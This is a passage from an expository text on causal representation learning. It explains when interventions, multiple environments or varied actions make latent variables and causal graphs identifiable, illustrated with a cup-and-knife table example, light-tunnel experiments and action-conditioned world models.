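Conversely, anything the designer wants to exclude must differ between the two photographs in some of the pairs. Suppose both photographs are always taken within a minute of each other. The daylight is then the same in both, so it belongs to the content along with the knife. A learned coordinate could be the knife's position plus some multiple of the brightness, and a threshold on it that is correct at noon would be wrong in the evening. Training on these pictures cannot rule out this mistake, because a model that learns the knife's true position and one that learns the mixture satisfy the objective equally well.

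The number of shared latents is easier to check. If the encoder has too few output dimensions, it learns a mixture of the content that is the same for both pictures in a pair. If it has too many, the entropy term pushes style into the extra ones, and the two outputs differ. With enough data, a designer could add dimensions one at a time and keep the largest number for which the outputs still match. For the pairs above, the designer would find two shared latents, the knife and the daylight. If they had expected only the knife, they would know that something else had stayed the same.

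## Recovery from interventions

Take again the sensor from the time-series example, which records the 45-degree mixture x₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and x₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 of two independent latents with variance 1. The covariance matrix of the recordings is the identity, so it gives no hint of which directions belong to the latents. Now suppose an experimenter intervenes and raises the variance of z₁ to 4. The covariance matrix becomes

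[[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]].

Its leading eigenvector, with eigenvalue 4, points along (1, 1), the direction in which the recording moves when z₁ changes. Projecting x onto this direction gives z₁ up to sign and scale. This method needs only one batch of recordings from before the change and another from after it, whereas the methods of the last section need matched pairs.

The intervention reveals less about z₂. If we know that the latents are independent, z₂ must lie along the perpendicular direction (−1, 1). But if z₁ may influence z₂, then z₂ + a·z₁ fits both batches equally well for any number a, because an arrow from z₁ to this new variable explains their correlation. We also need an intervention on z₂ to rule out the wrong values of a.

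### One intervention per latent

On the table, people lay the knife beside the cup. If we measure each object from its average place, the causal model is c = u_c and k = c + u_k, and we can let both random terms be Gaussian with variance 1. An experimenter adds two batches of frames to the ordinary ones. In the cup batch, a machine scatters the cup more widely, with variance 4, and people lay the knife beside it as usual. In the knife batch, the machine drops the knife at random, also with variance 4, wherever the cup happens to be. Subtracting the log-density of an arrangement in the ordinary frames from its log-density in each new batch gives, up to a constant,

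cup batch: ⅜c²

knife batch: ½(k − c)² − ⅛k².

The cup, which has no causes in the model, has one square, and the knife has two because its old mechanism involves the cup and its new one does not.

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) turns this count into an algorithm for linear mixing and linear causal equations. For each batch, the algorithm computes the inverse covariance matrix of the recordings, which contains the coefficients of a Gaussian log-density, and subtracts the inverse covariance matrix of the ordinary frames. The difference has rank 1 if the intervened latent has no causes and rank 2 otherwise. The algorithm first uses the rank 1 batches to recover the latents without causes, then works from causes to effects. In the knife batch, the cup's position c and the knife's position k are independent, so the only linear combinations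 of the two that are uncorrelated with c are multiples of k.

Squires and colleagues prove that ordinary data and one perfect intervention on each latent identify the latents and the graph up to a relabelling that respects the arrows, once a convention fixes the scales. The learner can work out from the ranks how many latents there are, which one each intervention changed, and which batch is the ordinary one. The ranks also allow a partial check that each intervention changed only one mechanism, because a batch that differs from the ordinary one by a matrix of rank 3 or more must come from an intervention that changed several. Squires and colleagues describe a statistical test along these lines.

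With fewer interventions, recovery can fail. In their numerical example, Z₂ influences Z₁, and the only intervention reduces the variance of Z₂ to a quarter of its original value. The recordings have covariance [[20, −16], [−16, 13]] before the intervention and [[8, −7], [−7, 6.25]] after it. Two different models reproduce both matrices. One has the mixing matrix [[−2, 2], [2, −1]] and an arrow from Z₂ to Z₁, and the other has the mixing matrix [[−2, 4], [2, −3]] and no arrow. In the table example, this corresponds to having only the cup batch, which cannot rule out the false solution from the first section, the knife's offset k − c.

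Having only the knife batch is better but still not enough. Squires and colleagues note that the learner can then tell that the cup influences the knife, but their preliminary computations suggest that the mixing is not identifiable. In our example, the pair (c + k, k − 4c) fits the ordinary frames and the knife batch exactly as well as (c, k) does. The sum c + k has variance 5 in both batches, like a variable that was not intervened on, and k − 4c depends on it in the ordinary frames but not in the knife batch. A learner could therefore mistake the sum of the two positions for the position of the cup.

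These are worst cases, and they rely on Gaussian noise. With non-Gaussian noise, the shape of the distribution contains further information, which this algorithm does not use.

### When the interventions are soft

Suppose that the machine only weakens the cup's influence on the knife, so that k = ½c + ũ in the knife batch. The combination uncorrelated with the cup is then k − ½c, and a learner that assumes a perfect intervention will mistake this for the knife. Soft interventions like this one leave each latent mixed with its ancestors, the variables upstream of it in the graph, but they do reveal the causal order. If people also lay a fork beside the knife, the learner finds that the cup is upstream of the fork, but not whether the cup also influences the fork directly.

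The left-handed person in the first section laid the knife on the other side of the cup, so k = c − 15 + u_k. This is an even weaker kind of soft intervention, since it changes only the noise term's mean and leaves the cup's influence unchanged. A model whose second latent is the offset k − c fits the left-hander's frames with no arrow between its latents. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, call this a pure noise intervention and show that if all interventions are of this type, any causal graph is compatible with the data.

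Like other linear ambiguities, this one affects the 20-centimetre rule only slightly. But a rule about the knife alone would go wrong if an engineer applied it directly to the learned coordinate k − ½c, which is off by 15 cm when the cup is 30 cm from its usual place.

### Curved mixing

In their main result, Buchholz and colleagues assume that the latents follow linear equations with Gaussian noise, but allow any smooth invertible mixing function. They prove that one perfect intervention on each latent is then enough to recover the latents up to order and scale, along with the graph, even when the intervention targets are unknown.

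The proof by Buchholz and colleagues uses the log-ratios from the two batches above. As in time-contrastive learning, the camera's contribution cancels, so the frames alone determine these ratios. In the cup batch, every model that fits gives each frame the same value of ⅜c². If another such model's first latent is ĉ, the ratio is smallest where c = 0 and also where ĉ = 0, so ĉ² is a multiple of c². Working through the other latents in causal order, they show that the learned latents are an invertible matrix times the true ones. The theorem for linear mixing then completes the proof. The part of the proof that derives the matrix also works for soft interventions, including the left-hander's.

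They tested how far the assumptions could be loosened.

- With two fewer interventions than latents, even recovery up to a matrix can fail.
- Without any assumption about the noise distribution, the theorem is false.
- Interventions that set a variable to one fixed value are not enough. If the machine always puts the cup on the same spot, its frames cover only a thin slice of all possible frames, and no density ratio is available for the others.

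The method trains a network to distinguish data collected under each intervention from data collected without one, and the network's last layer has the same quadratic form as the log-ratio. In simulations with ten latents and 100 observed variables, the method reached an MCC of 0.98, against 0.62 for a variational autoencoder and 0.17 for the linear method of Squires and colleagues. On drawn images of balls, where the latents were the balls' coordinates, it reached 0.87 with two balls, 0.94 with five and 0.89 with ten. The variational autoencoder scored no higher than 0.31 on these images.

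All the interventions in these nonlinear and image tests moved the average position of a variable as well as its spread. Without such a shift the theorem still holds, but Buchholz and colleagues report that training often fails to find the best solution. (A later section describes how the method did on photographs from a physical light tunnel.)

Restricting the mixing function makes interventions with a fixed value useful again. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022), by Ahuja and colleagues, assumes that the picture is a polynomial function of the latents and allows the latents to influence one another nonlinearly. An autoencoder with a polynomial decoder then recovers the latents up to a matrix and a shift. The method next searches for a combination of the learned coordinates that stays constant across the frames in which the cup never moved. Any combination that includes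 the knife varies, so the constant one must give the cup's position, up to scale and shift. The method needs no Gaussian assumption, but its users have to justify the polynomial assumption.

### Two interventions per latent, with no formulas assumed

Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) drop the restrictions on the form of both the mixing function and the causal equations, but require two different perfect interventions on each latent. Suppose the machine drops the knife at random in two batches, with a different spread in each. In both batches, the cup follows its usual mechanism and the knife's position doesn't depend on the cup. When we subtract the two log-densities, the cup and camera terms cancel, leaving a function r(k) of the knife's position alone. A rival model that fits must satisfy r̂(k̂) = r(k) for every frame, so k̂ can depend only on k, except where r̂ is flat. The remaining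 ambiguity is component-wise.

One intervention per latent is not enough for this argument, because comparing the knife batch with the ordinary frames gives a function of both k and c. For two latents, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove identifiability from one intervention on each, but they have to exclude models whose distributions happen to match in a finely tuned way.

The learner also has to know which two batches share a target. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that, for interventions on single variables, this is equivalent to knowing all the targets up to a relabelling. The term "unknown interventions" therefore understates what is required. The experimenter need not name the variables but must be able to intervene on the same one in two different ways.

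### Soft changes and general environments

Other work allows soft interventions and tries to reduce the ambiguity. Varıcı and colleagues (2024) use the score, the gradient of the log-density. When only the knife's mechanism changes, the score changes only in the entries for the knife and its direct causes, so a learner can look for coordinates in which each intervention changes as few entries as possible. According to a comparison by Ng and colleagues, this method recovers the latents up to their ancestors with linear mixing, and with nonlinear causal equations it recovers the full graph with less ambiguity. Jiaqi Zhang and colleagues (2023) recover the latents up to their ancestors with polynomial mixing.

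Ng and colleagues go further. They allow any number of mechanisms to change in each batch, softly or perfectly, and do not require knowing which ones changed. They call such batches general environments. For example, data from a kitchen on Mondays and on Tuesdays would qualify if people's habits differ enough between the two days. The mixing function can be any smooth invertible map, but each latent must equal a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and these functions cannot be linear in every environment.

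The method recovers the full graph, but each learned coordinate may still mix a latent with its surrounding parents, which are the direct causes of the latent that also directly influence everything it influences. Suppose a scene contains only a cup and a knife, and the cup's position influences the knife's. The knife influences nothing, so the cup counts as a surrounding parent, and the knife's coordinate can be any mixture of the two positions. If people also lay a fork beside the knife without looking at the cup, the knife's coordinate no longer mixes in the cup's position. Replacing the knife's position with its offset from the cup would make the fork depend on both the offset and the cup, and the method selects for models with fewer links. The fork's own coordinate may still contain some of the knife's position, because the fork influences nothing.

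For n latents with e links between them, t triangles of links and s latents that influence no other latent, the theorem of Ng and colleagues requires at least 3n + 3e + t − 2s + 1 environments. The minimum rises from 8 for the cup and the knife to 14 when the fork joins them, and the environments must also differ in sufficiently varied ways. The experiments are all simulations with three latents. In the one modeled on the cup, knife and fork, the method recovered the first two latents cleanly but not the third, as the theorem predicts.

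| Result | Mixing | Latent model | Interventions | Knowledge of targets | Ambiguity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect per latent | None | Order (scale set by convention) |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One soft per latent, not pure noise | None | Mixing with ancestors |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Any smooth invertible | Linear, Gaussian | One perfect per latent | None | Order and scale |
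| Ahuja and colleagues | Polynomial | Nonlinear allowed | One per latent, fixing its value | None | Order, scale and shift |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any smooth invertible | Any smooth | Two perfect per latent | Which batches share a target | Component-wise |
| Varıcı and colleagues | Linear | Nonlinear | One soft per latent | None | Mixing with surrounding parents |
| Jiaqi Zhang and colleagues | Polynomial | Nonlinear | One soft per latent | None | Mixing with ancestors |
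| Ng and colleagues | Any smooth invertible | Nonlinear, additive Gaussian noise | Many general environments | None | Mixing with surrounding parents |

### Many variables at once

Apart from the general environments, every result in the table needs at least one batch per latent, so a system with 1,000 latents needs at least 1,000 experiments. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that a number of experiments proportional to log d can be enough for d latents if each experiment intervenes on many latents together and the mixing is linear. The interventions hold each targeted latent at a constant value.

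Suppose a table holds six things that can vary, and an experimenter films four sessions.

| Session | Held still | Free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup, knife, fork | Plate, glass, lamp |
| 2 | Cup, plate, glass | Knife, fork, lamp |
| 3 | Knife, plate, lamp | Cup, fork, glass |
| 4 | Fork, glass, lamp | Cup, knife, plate |

In each session, the recordings vary only along the directions that belong to the free objects. With linear mixing, these directions span a subspace that the learner can find from the covariance matrix. The subspaces of sessions 3 and 4 share only one direction, which must be the cup's because the cup is free in both. The learner can find the directions of the other five objects in the same way. It doesn't need the table's middle column, since the dimensions of the subspaces and of their intersections show which objects stood still in each session.

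The design works because, for any two objects, each is held still in some session where the other is free. By a classical result in combinatorics, four sessions can achieve this for at most six objects, and 13 sessions are enough for 1,000.

This is consistent with the lower bound of Squires and colleagues, which applies to interventions with a single target. A single-target experiment distinguishes one latent from the rest, whereas a multi-target experiment splits all the latents into two groups, and the number of possible targeting patterns doubles with each experiment. Lee and colleagues point out that about log d experiments are necessary even when every variable is recorded and the targets are known, so the order of growth cannot improve. Bing and colleagues had already used interventions on several variables in *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions*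 (2023), also with linear mixing and fixed values.

The sessions identify the latents but not the arrows between them. To identify the arrows, Lee and colleagues require two ordinary batches between which each latent's noise variance changes by a different factor. Suppose that on busy days the variance of u_c doubles and that of u_k triples. Among all combinations of the two positions, the variance grows by the smallest factor for c and the largest for k − c. The presence of c in the second combination shows that the cup influences the knife. If both noise variances doubled, the variance of every combination would double too, and the arrow could not be identified.

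### How much data this takes

Most of these theorems assume unlimited data, so they don't show how much data recovery needs in practice. Squires and colleagues had measurements of gene activity in about 90,000 lung cancer cells, covering 83 different mutations of one gene. To test their algorithm on realistic effects, they fitted a model to ten of the mutations and generated new data from it. Because these effects were weaker than in their earlier simulations, they used between one million and 100 million simulated cells.

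Lee and colleagues prove error bounds for their method. With n recordings from p sensors, and at most r latents free in any session, the average error per latent in the mixing matrix shrinks at least as fast as √(r log(pn)/n). Halving this bound takes about four times the data. They cite earlier work on single-variable interventions with an error bound that shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times the data. Recovering every arrow in the causal graph correctly is harder, because the weakest causal effect must exceed a multiple of √(d² log(pn)/n), where d is the number of latents. If d doubles, detecting an equally weak effect takes about four times as many recordings.

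The bounds omit constant factors, so they can't be used to calculate how many frames of the table to film. They also get worse when two latents affect the sensors in almost the same way. The main text reports no experiments. The model also assumes noiseless sensors, but real sensors have noise along every direction, which matters because the method counts dimensions.

*Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (Wu, von Kügelgen and Blei, 2026) allows for sensor noise. Its algorithm moves each noisy reading towards values that are more common in its batch, and uses the causal graph to share information between batches. On simulated data, some of it based on a network of signalling proteins, the algorithm recovered the latents more accurately than the methods it was compared with. But it needs a known causal graph, unlike the other paper, which assumes perfect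 sensors. It also assumes that all the intervention targets are known and that different latents affect the sensors in perpendicular directions.

### Who could intervene on a real scene

A robot arm could produce both the cup batch and the knife batch. For the first, it would put the cup in a random spot before anyone lays the knife. For the second, it would move the knife to a random spot only after people had finished, because a person who saw the knife's new place might move the cup to match, and the intervention would then change two variables. The arm would also have to leave the frame before the camera takes its picture.

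Intervening on every latent is harder, because under the theorems everything that affects the picture counts as a latent, including the daylight, the tilt of the camera and the tablecloth. In a laboratory, researchers can control each of these with a lamp or a motor. In a kitchen, daylight changes on its own, but it changes together with the time of day and people's habits, so its changes resemble the general environments of Ng and colleagues more than an intervention on one variable. On a public road, researchers may not place pedestrians at random. They can do so in a simulator, but the guarantee then applies only to the simulator's pictures.

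Biologists are in a better position, as they can switch off chosen genes in living cells and measure thousands of cells per experiment. Lee and colleagues name experiments that perturb several genes at a time as a natural use for their design. Many biological interventions are soft, though, and Ng and colleagues mention RNA interference, which reduces a gene's activity without removing it. A drug may also affect several mechanisms, and Squires and colleagues suggest selecting compounds that act on only one. (For a world model, the obvious experimenter is the agent itself, and a later section covers its actions as interventions.)

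When a robot arm drops a knife at a random spot, the engineer usually knows the spot, so each image of the knife comes with a label. The engineer can then train a model to predict the knife's position from the images, without an identifiability theorem. The theorems matter most when someone can disturb a variable but cannot measure it, as when a drug blocks a protein whose level nobody records.

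## Three methods tested on a physical light tunnel

To test these methods outside a simulation, researchers need a real system whose latents they know but can hide from the learner. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a light tunnel, a long chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera that photographs the lamp through two rotating polarising filters. A computer sets the five true latents, which are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs and the polariser angles θ₁ and θ₂. The tunnel returns the photographs, along with readings of the light at three points, the lamp's electric current and the polariser angles.

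Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the LED settings until the camera overexposes. The polarisers dim the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀, where β₀ stands for the light that passes even when the filters are crossed. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, so the settings (10°, 50°) and (30°, 70°) dim the light equally. The photographs still differ, because reflections off the polariser frames form a halo from which one can infer each angle. This matters because the theorems need an invertible mixing function. Gamella and colleagues clarified the point in an erratum, after discussions with Francesco Locatello, a co-author of one of the tested methods, and his colleagues.

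They also checked that the inputs can be recovered from the photographs. A small network trained on 5,000 photographs labelled with the true inputs predicted all five inputs for 500 other photographs, with an average R² of 0.976 on one data set and 0.914 on another. The tested methods had no such labels, so they should not be expected to match these figures.

The tunnel's noise does not fit the theory. The lamp dims its LEDs by switching them on and off 2,000 times a second, which interferes with the camera, and the camera also adds noise. The relative strength of these two noise sources depends on the polariser angles. A photograph is therefore neither a fixed function of the inputs nor a fixed function plus independent noise.

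### Data built to fit each method

Gamella and colleagues chose one method that uses interventions, one that uses multiple views and one that uses time series. They favoured methods whose code was public or available from the authors. For each method they generated inputs that met its assumptions about the latents, so that only the real optics could violate the theory's assumptions.

- **Interventions.** The method of Buchholz and colleagues assumes linear causal equations with Gaussian noise, so the computer drew the five inputs from such equations. It recorded 10,000 photographs under ordinary conditions and 10,000 for each input after shifting that input's mean, 60,000 in all.
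- **Views.** For the multi-view method of Yao, Xu and colleagues, the experimenters pooled the same 60,000 settings and divided the outputs into four views. The photograph depends on all five inputs. The lamp's current and the first two light sensors depend only on the colours, and each angle sensor depends on one polariser. Comparing the photograph with an angle sensor should therefore isolate that angle.
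- **Time series.** For CITRIS, the computer produced a sequence of 100,000 steps. Red and the first polariser wandered at random, green followed red, and blue followed green. The second polariser turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. In 70% of the steps, the computer set one randomly chosen input to a random value, and CITRIS received a log of these interventions.

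As a control, they made a second version of each data set with a simulator that always gives the same output for the same inputs. It calculates the sensor readings with formulas from physics and the sensors' data sheets, and generates the images with a small neural network trained on 108,900 real photographs. The images have no noise but lose some of the fine detail in the halo.

### What the methods recovered

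| Method and score | Real data | Simulated data | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional method, MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Interventional method, errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CITRIS, average R² for each input from its own group of coordinates | 0.092 | 0.120 | 1 |
| CITRIS, highest R² for an input from another input's group | 0.620 | 0.636 | 0 |

The interventional method did fairly well on simulated images but failed on real ones, where its MCC was 0.285. A rotation that mixes five uncorrelated latents evenly would score 0.45, so the lower score suggests that the method lost information as well as mixing the latents. The estimated causal graphs also differed widely between the five training runs. Trying 54 combinations of training settings did not help much, with average scores between 0.18 and 0.36.

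There are two reasons to interpret the graph errors with some caution. Gamella and colleagues used the true number of arrows to choose how many to keep, and that number would be unknown in an application. They also describe the interventions only as shifts of the mean. If a shifted input still depended on its causes as before, these were the pure noise interventions of the last section, which cannot determine the graph.

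The multi-view method recovered the colours when it compared photographs with the light readings. With one typical choice of settings, R² was 0.81 for red, 0.71 for green and 0.88 for blue, but it was also 0.64 for the second polariser's angle, which should not be in this block. Some of this is expected because the inputs influence one another, and the erratum also corrects a statement about how R² behaves. Gamella and colleagues therefore count a block as recovered if the scores inside it are high. The colours meet that standard, but a gap of 0.07 between green and the second polariser is weak evidence that the method separated the two. It would help to know how well the true colours predict the polariser's angle.

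The method failed for the polarisers, although this task looked easier because each angle sensor reports its angle almost perfectly. In most settings the R² for the angle that the two views share was between 0.2 and 0.5. This score is an average over two encoders. The encoder for the angle sensor had learned the angle, but the encoder for the photographs had not. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the halo is harder to learn from than the colours, which have separate channels in the image, but they call this a guess made after the fact. The results on simulated data were about equally poor.

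CITRIS performed poorly on both versions. A group of coordinates assigned to one input contained almost no information about that input, while at least one group predicted an input it was not assigned to with an R² above 0.6. Longer training, a different model of the transitions and a fixed assignment of coordinates to inputs did not improve the result. The original CITRIS experiments used the true latents to choose among trained models. Gamella and colleagues left this step out because nobody would have those latents in practice, and they found no sign that omitting it made the result worse.

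### Wrong assumption or failed training

An identifiability theorem guarantees recovery of the latents if the data meet its assumptions and training finds the best solution with unlimited data. A method can fail because either condition does not hold. Gamella and colleagues call these cases misspecification and optimisation failure, and their simulator helps to distinguish them. Its data have no noise and its latents follow the method's assumptions, so the theorem should apply. If a method fails on the simulated data, the likely cause is the training, the network's architecture or the amount of data. If it succeeds on them but fails on real photographs, the cause is something the simulator left out.

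Only the interventional method shows this second pattern, so only its failure can be traced to the real mixing function. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise. The method has to detect how each intervention changes the distribution of images, and noise may hide these changes. This explanation is plausible because noise is the main difference between the two data sets, but the simulator also smooths the halo. The experiment also doesn't show whether more photographs would help. If they would, the noise increased the amount of data needed for recovery without making it impossible.

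The multi-view method and CITRIS failed even on the simulated data. The real optics may harm them too, but the test can't show this because neither method learned the latents from clean images. Gamella and colleagues conclude that both causes probably contribute. They ruled out some simpler explanations by checking that the training loss went down, searching over training settings, and first running the code on synthetic data like that of the original papers.

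One of their own checks suggests that, for the polariser angles, optimisation failed on the real data as well. When they trained the multi-view method's image encoder with labels, it recovered the angles from real photographs with an R² of 0.993. The encoder could therefore have agreed with the angle sensors almost perfectly, as the multi-view objective requires, but training without labels did not find this solution.

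CITRIS is harder to diagnose because its many parts interact during training, and a fault in one can spoil the others. Gamella and colleagues suggest testing it on a simpler version with only the three colours.

Theorists have started to study what happens when assumptions hold only approximately. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (2025) shows that some identifiability results fail under arbitrarily small violations of their assumptions, but recovery is robust when the latents are independent and the mixing function is close to a local isometry. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, study noise that depends on the latents, as it does in the tunnel. In their chest X-ray example, the depth of the patient's breath may depend on the disease and changes many regions of the image at once. The lamp's flicker can also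 affect many pixels at once.

Their theorem divides each observation into three parts and limits how strongly the parts may depend on one another given the latents. If this dependence is small enough, the latents are recoverable up to an invertible map. Otherwise, the error bound grows with the dependence. Component-wise recovery also requires independent latents, but the tunnel's inputs were not independent.

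### How far the test reaches

Because a computer chose the inputs, the tunnel tests only the mixing function, not whether real causes follow the equations that the methods assume. Gamella and colleagues add that only a negative result is informative, because a method that fails in such a simple system will probably fail in more complex ones, while one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere.

The first half of that inference is more convincing for the interventional method, since every real camera has noise. A training failure may be specific to these images, and CITRIS had done well on synthetic scenes that look far more complicated. The failures also depend on details that the theory ignores. For example, the interventional method worked only if the noise terms in the causal equations had mean zero, although the mixing function could absorb any constant shift. Gamella and colleagues see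 this fragility as an obstacle in itself and argue that the field now needs reliable implementations as much as weaker assumptions.

### When the scores mislead

The scores can also be wrong. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested them on artificial representations of known quality. They show that MCC rises when the latents are correlated, even if the representation is no less mixed. Suppose the learned coordinates are c + ½k and ½c + k, where c and k are the positions of the cup and the knife, with equal variance. The MCC is 0.89 if the positions are uncorrelated and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, as it might be if people lay the knife beside the cup. MCC can also be high by chance when there are many coordinates and few samples. With half as many coordinates as samples, pure noise scored 0.83. Joshi and colleagues recommend scoring a random encoder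 alongside the real one, and preferring R² when the latents are correlated, although R² cannot show whether a representation is mixed. A newer score, T-MEX, from *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025), uses tests of conditional independence, but it also failed to meet some of their requirements.

These problems do not account for the failure in the tunnel. With five coordinates and as few as 1,000 photographs, chance matches would produce an MCC of only about 0.06, and correlation between the inputs would more likely raise a score than lower it. The 0.891 on simulated images is more doubtful, because the inputs were correlated there too and the learned coordinates could score that high while still mixing some of the inputs.

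### Later tests

*CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the tunnel's data set to predict how the red LEDs affect a light sensor while the polariser angles are hidden. It does not try to recover latents. Other recent tests rely on simulators, which provide the true latents for more complicated scenes. *CausalVerse* (2025), for example, offers realistic simulated images and videos with known causal graphs. On its robot videos, the contrastive method that Li and colleagues trained for *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* reached an R² of 0.92 but an MCC of only 0.36.

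In the most direct successor, *ROPES*, Kulkarni, Datta and colleagues (2025) recovered a robot arm's joint angles from images without labelled poses. For each joint, they collected two sets of images in which that joint moved according to a different distribution, and trained an autoencoder so that switching between the two sets affected only one learned coordinate. The recovered angles correlated strongly with the true ones, and a competing method needed a substantial amount of labelled data to do better. But only the joints varied, while the camera, lighting and background stayed fixed, and the images came from a simulator, so it remains unclear whether the method would work with the kind of noise that a real camera adds.

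## World models that take actions as input

A robot that plans with a world model has to compare pushes that nobody has tried. A model can represent every object's position correctly and still predict the wrong result of a push, so recovering the positions is not enough for planning.

In this example, a robot arm pushes a cup on a slightly hollow tray. The cup's position to the right of the middle is z, in units of 10 cm, and the strength of the arm's push to the right is a. The cup's next position is 0.8z + 0.5a plus random noise. During recording, the arm follows a fixed policy (a rule that picks an action for each state), a = −0.4z, which always pushes the cup back towards the middle. The table compares three predictors that all receive the true z.

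| Predictor | Prediction when a = −0.4z | Prediction for z = 1, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8z + 0.5a (the true one) | 0.6z | 1.3 |
| 0.6z | 0.6z | 0.6 |
| z + a | 0.6z | 2.0 |

All three fit the recordings equally well, and so does (0.6 + 0.4b)z + ba for any number b. If b is negative, the model predicts that a push to the right moves the cup to the left. The recordings determine only the factor 0.6, which combines the effect of the tray with the arm's policy. Longer recordings of the same policy would not separate the two.

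If a knife is 30 cm to the right of the middle, the push in the last column breaks the 20-centimetre rule, because on average the cup would end up at 13 cm, which is 17 cm from the knife. With the predictor 0.6z, the estimated position is 6 cm, which is 24 cm from the knife, so a planner that relied on it would allow the push.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem in *AnyGoal*. If the policy always takes the same action in the same state, a predictor can ignore the action, predict whatever usually follows that state, and still have no training error.

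*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) points out that a model that predicts outcomes from recorded actions describes the effects of interventions only if the actions vary enough and a causal argument supports that reading. For example, people may push a full cup twice as hard as an empty one. If a full cup moves half as far under the same force, both cups travel the same distance, and pushing harder appears to have no effect in the recordings. Varied pushes are not enough here because the cup's weight affects both the force and the distance, and the frames don't show it.

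### Two margins

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove a theorem about when training recovers both the state and the effects of actions. They study an action-conditioned joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which an encoder h turns each frame x into a vector and a predictor F estimates the vector for the next frame x′. Training minimises

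E‖h(x′) − F(h(x), a)‖²,

and the encoder's outputs must have a standard Gaussian distribution, which prevents the encoder from giving every frame the same vector.

The theorem assumes that the camera's map g from the latents z to the frame is invertible. It also assumes that the next state is Az + Ba plus Gaussian noise, where a is the action and the noise is independent of the state and the action. The state and the action are jointly Gaussian, and the latents are standard Gaussian at every step. The predictor must be continuous and flexible enough to represent the best possible prediction. Under these assumptions, recovery depends on two margins.

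- **The spectral margin** is λmin(R) − λmax(R)², where R is the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state, and λmin and λmax are its smallest and largest eigenvalues. Every latent has variance 1, so an eigenvalue of R is the share of the variance in its direction that the current state and action predict.
- **The action margin** is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of a given z. It measures how much the actions still vary once we know the state, in the direction where they vary least.

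If both margins are positive, every solution with the lowest possible loss satisfies h(g(z)) = Qz and F(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The state is therefore orthogonally identifiable, and the predictor is the true one written in the coordinates given by Q. In the cup example the action margin is zero because z fully determines the action, a = −0.4z.

For two latents with R = diag(0.9, 0.85), the spectral margin is 0.85 − 0.9² = 0.04, so the guarantee holds. For R = diag(0.9, 0.5), the margin is 0.5 − 0.9² = −0.31, so the guarantee does not hold. A curved function of the first latent can then be up to 81% predictable, while the second latent is only 50% predictable, so an encoder might lower its loss by mixing the two. Training may still succeed, but the proof no longer rules out such mixtures.

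The condition is stricter when something in the scene hardly changes. If one latent is 99% predictable, all the others must be more than 98% predictable. A lamp that hardly changes could therefore void the guarantee for a knife that people often move.

The policy also affects this margin, because R includes the effect of the actions. In the failing example, an arm could bring R to diag(0.9, 0.85) by pushing the second object at random, if the pushes accounted for a further 35% of that object's variance and the noise shrank to match. The guarantee would then hold again.

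Once the encoder has found Qz, the best predictor on the recorded data is Q(Az + Ba). If the action margin is positive, this holds for every state and action, because the Gaussian distribution then gives every region some probability, and two continuous functions that agree almost everywhere agree everywhere. A real arm's motors have limits, so its recordings would support this conclusion only within the range of forces it tried. The action margin is a minimum over directions, so if the arm varies its sideways pushes but always presses down in the same way, the margin is zero and the data do not determine the effect of pressing harder.

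### Errors on untried actions

In theory, any variation in the actions is enough, but this assumes perfect training on unlimited data. Suppose the arm's push is −0.4z plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise in the cup's movement has variance 0.64. The wrong predictor z + a then has an average squared error of 0.6425, compared with 0.64 for the true one, and this 0.4% difference is easy to miss. If the pushes vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 1, the wrong predictor's extra error is 0.25, or 100 times as large.

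The size of the data set matters for the same reason. If the true effect of a push is 0.5 and an engineer who knows z estimates it by fitting a linear formula, the standard error is about 0.8 after 100 recorded steps and 0.08 after 10,000. If the pushes varied ten times as much, 100 steps would give the same precision as 10,000 do here.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general version. For any action margin ρ and any δ > 0, there is a predictor whose extra error is δ on the recorded actions and δ/ρ on actions that vary around the same average with variance 1 in every direction. This is a worst case for nearly optimal predictors and doesn't describe a typical one. Their other bound shows that the effect of encoder errors on the predicted transitions grows at most in proportion to 1 over the spectral margin. It contains unspecified constants, so an engineer could not use it to calculate a particular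 model's error.

They tested both margins in simulations with two latents, two-dimensional actions and four curved observation maps, such as a spiral. Each training run used 100,000 recorded steps. In the first test, the actions were independent of the state, and the weaker direction's predictable share rose from 0.1 to 0.6 while the stronger one's stayed at 0.6. The errors in both the state and the transitions fell steadily, with no abrupt change when that share passed 0.36, where the spectral margin changes sign. This supports the view that a positive margin is sufficient but not necessary.

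In the second test, the policy was a = √(1 − σ²)Kz + ση, where K is a rotation by 45 degrees and η is standard Gaussian noise. The action margin is σ². Each action has the same overall distribution for every σ, so a histogram of the actions would be the same however random the policy was. At σ = 0, the model predicted the results of recorded actions accurately but made large errors on actions drawn from a wider distribution, because the data determined only the sum A + BK and not A and B separately. These errors shrank as σ rose. The error in the state stayed low throughout, so the model recovered the state even when it did not recover the effects of actions.

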